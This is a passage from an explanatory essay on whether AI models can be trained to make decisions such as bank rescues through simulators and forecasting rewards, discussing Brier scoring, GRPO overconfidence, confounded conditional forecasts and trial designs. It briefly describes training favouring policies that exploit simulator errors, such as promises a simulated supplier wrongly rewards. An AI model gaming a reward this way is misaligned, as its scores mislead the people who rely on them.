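A simulator can produce unlimited outcomes, but they reflect only the causes that its programmers built in. Suppose the ministry builds one in which three banks fail every year and rescuing a bank reduces the risk of a wider crisis from 50% to 40%. A million simulated years would show 1.2 crises a year with rescues and 1.5 without, with almost no sampling error. But in the earlier example, promising to rescue every bank led to more failures and 1.6 crises a year. This simulator can't produce that result because it fixes the number of failures. A model trained on it would learn to promise rescues, and further training would only make it more confident in that policy.

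Small errors can also add up over a sequence of decisions. Suppose that at each step, the simulator gets the probability of any event wrong by at most $\varepsilon$. Then for any policy with $H$ decisions,

$$\left|V_{\text{simulated}}-V_{\text{real}}\right|\le H\varepsilon .$$

Replacing the simulator with the real world one decision at a time changes the chance of success by at most $\varepsilon$ per decision, so the total error over $H$ decisions is at most $H\varepsilon$. With ten decisions and errors of up to 3 percentage points each, the simulated chance of success could be wrong by up to 30 points, however many times the simulation runs.

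That is a worst case, and errors in opposite directions will often cancel out. But training selects policies with high simulated scores, so it tends to favour those whose scores the errors inflate. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark in which an AI system runs a vending machine business and a language model plays the supplier. The simulated supplier could reward promises that a real one would not have believed. In their own benchmark, they avoided this by making customers follow explicit rules, but the results then depend on those rules.

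The simulated rival responds to any improvement in the company's product by raising customers' expectations by 20–50% of the improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generally did better when the rival was weakened, and removing the rival made the task much easier. Real rivals might also cut prices, sue, or leave the market. The simulator also omits fundraising, security and legal compliance, and it reduces the product to a single number for quality. A founder's most important decision may be to sell something else, which no model can learn to do in this simulator.

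The battery exercise has a similar limitation. One of its authors, the business scholar Clayton Christensen, was known for arguing that successful companies tend to neglect new technologies until it is too late. A player who invests early in the emerging technology is following his advice. In an industry where the new technology fails, that investment would be wasted and the newer models' caution might look wise.

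Simulators are more useful where people already understand the rules, such as how a bank's cash changes when depositors leave. They can also show which assumption a decision depends on. In the rescue example, a promise to rescue every bank reduces the number of crises as long as bank failures rise by less than 25%, to fewer than $1.5/0.4=3.75$ a year. The ministry can then look for evidence on how much more risk bankers take when they expect help. Developers could also train a model on many simulators with different assumptions so that it depends less on any one of them, though this covers only assumptions that somebody thought of.

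### Learning from questions that resolve within weeks

Training on forecasts avoids this problem, because the real world supplies the answers. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a fairly small language model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. In a second experiment they added 100,000 questions that a program had generated. For each question, the model read news headlines from before a certain date, gave a probability $p$, and received the reward

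$$R=-(p-y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The squared error is called the *Brier score*, and lower is better. If the event's true probability is $q$, the expected score is $(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$, which is lowest when $p=q$. For an event with a 60% probability, a forecaster scores 0.24 on average by answering 60% and 0.33 by answering 90%. A single outcome is very noisy feedback, but over many questions the model does best by giving accurate probabilities.

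GRPO, the common training method described earlier, undermined this. Suppose an event has a 90% probability and the model makes two attempts, answering 90% and 100%. The answer of 100% scores 0.01 better if the event happens and 0.19 worse if it does not, so the answer of 90% is better on average. But GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, so the better attempt always gets +1 and the worse one −1, whatever the size of the difference. The overconfident answer therefore gets +1 nine times out of ten, and training favors it.

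In the experiments, 39% of the forecasts from a model trained with standard GRPO were in the bottom or top tenth of the scale, compared with 8% for a model trained without the division. Turtel and colleagues got their best results from a different method that also avoids the division.

They tested the models on 1,265 questions from after the training period.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
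| Always answering 50% | 0.250 |
| The model before training | 0.215 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 |
| The trained model, combining seven forecasts per question | 0.190 |
| Polymarket's prices | 0.151 |

Training closed about 40% of the gap between the original model and the market. In simulated betting on every question, the trained model made $52 and o1 made $39. A forecaster can be less accurate than the market overall and still make money if it is right often enough when the two disagree. Three of the five researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, the company that owns the question generator, so an independent replication would be valuable. The comparison with o1 is out of date, and stronger models may have narrowed the gap with the market.

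The method needs thousands of questions whose answers the model hasn't already learned. Turtel and colleagues took several precautions, such as using another model to find headlines that revealed the answer. This is manageable for questions that resolve within weeks but much harder for five-year outcomes. A model trained on text up to 2025 may have learned how every rescue before 2020 turned out, and the five-year outcome of a rescue after 2025 won't be known until the 2030s. A developer could train a model only on text from before 2015 and test it on the following ten years, but that model would have no information about the bank runs of 2023.

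*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) used a prediction tournament to test language models on forecasts closer to business strategy. The tournament covered 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter. All had launched after the models' training data ended. The models compared every pair of projects, in both orders, and predicted which would raise more. Csaszar and colleagues also asked 346 managers and three investors with MBAs to judge the projects from the same information.

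The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual ranking, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. It put about 79% of pairs in the right order. The human forecasters' correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.45, and combining their judgement with the models' did no better than the best model alone.

With 30 projects, the 95% interval around 0.74 runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.9, and the lead of the best of several models is probably partly luck. But several other models also scored above 0.60, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The study is a draft, and its figures may change. It measures how much money a project raised within weeks, which may have little to do with whether the company survived.

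### From forecasting to deciding

A good forecast is enough to make a decision if the decision doesn't affect the outcome. For example, someone investing a little money in one of the 30 projects could pick the one with the best forecast. But a bank rescue is supposed to change the outcome, so the ministry has to compare what would happen with and without it.

One solution is for the ministry to ask for *conditional forecasts* of how likely success is if the government rescues the bank and if it lets the bank fail. But even perfectly accurate answers can mislead. In the earlier severity example, 48% of rescued banks and 62% of abandoned ones succeeded, although rescue raised every bank's chance of success by ten percentage points. A forecaster who couldn't observe severity would do best to answer 48% and 62%. A government's choice to rescue a bank is evidence that the bank is a severe case,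 so it lowers the forecast even though the rescue itself helps. In the terms of Bareinboim and colleagues, the forecaster has answered a question about seeing when the ministry asked about doing.

The forecasts would be safe to compare if the forecaster had all the information that influenced the decision, because the choice of rescue would then reveal nothing new about the bank. A trained model also needs to have had this information for its training cases. If officials in those cases acted on private information, the model will have learned to treat a rescue as a bad sign, and it may still do so when the ministry gives it all the information behind the current decision.

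Randomisation would also work. Governments could decide some cases by lottery and score only the forecasts for those. But if they did this for one failing bank in 20, and three banks failed each year, they would get one usable forecast about every seven years.

Even a forecaster who can see everything gains little accuracy from learning what a rescue does. Take the severity example again, and compare the best possible Brier scores for forecasters with different knowledge:

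| What the forecaster knows | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the overall success rate | 55% | 0.2475 |
| Severity | 72% for mild cases, 38% for severe ones | 0.2186 |
| Severity, the decision and its effect | 80% or 70% for mild cases, 40% or 30% for severe ones | 0.2170 |

Knowing severity improves the score by 0.0289, while also knowing the decision and its effect improves it by only another 0.0016. The second improvement is small because governments usually rescued severe cases and abandoned mild ones, so severity alone predicts most of what happened. By the power formula, it would take about 3,800 resolved cases to show reliably that the third forecaster was better than the second. Rewarding accuracy therefore trains the model strongly to recognise banks in trouble, but only very weakly to learn what would save them.

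CEO-Bench offers some evidence that models that forecast better also make better decisions. Chen and colleagues asked each model to predict the company's cash four weeks ahead, and found that two of the most successful models made much smaller errors in the first month than three weaker ones. The models were forecasting the results of their own plans, which is closer to what the ministry needs than forecasting an election. But five models is a very small sample, and a stronger model could be better at both tasks without one skill causing the other.

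### A test on real decisions

To find out whether such training improves real decisions, researchers could study a decision that recurs often enough to measure. For instance, a state development bank might decide every week which struggling firms should get more time to repay their loans. The researchers would take two copies of one model and train only one of them on simulations and short-term forecasts. They would then stop all training and have both copies and the bank's officials recommend a decision for each firm.

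When the trained model and the officials agree, the outcome provides no evidence about which decides better. A trial that randomises only the cases where they disagree therefore needs far fewer firms. Suppose they disagree about one firm in five, and following the model in those cases would raise the success rate by ten percentage points. If researchers assigned every firm at random to the model or the officials, the average difference would be only two points, and they would need about 19,200 firms to detect it. If they randomised only the disagreements, they would need about 770 such cases, which would arise among 3,850 firms.

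This would show whether the model beats the officials, but not whether the special training is the reason. To test that, the researchers would need to randomise cases where the two copies disagree. If the copies disagreed on one firm in ten, the researchers would need about 7,700 firms. Random assignment would also remove hidden confounding.

The researchers should measure outcomes after three months, one year and five years. If the trained copy is ten points better at three months and no better at five years, it has learned to produce good early signs. They should also repeat the study on decisions less and less like the training tasks, such as whether to close a factory or replace a firm's management, and say in advance how much of the advantage they expect to remain.

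A good result would still come from ordinary firms, so the ministry would need a reason to think that the same causes apply to a large bank. It would have some reason to trust the model's advice on a rescue if the advantage stayed roughly the same as outcomes took longer and decisions became less familiar. If the advantage shrank at each step, the ministry should expect little benefit for a decision with a five-year wait and no close precedent.
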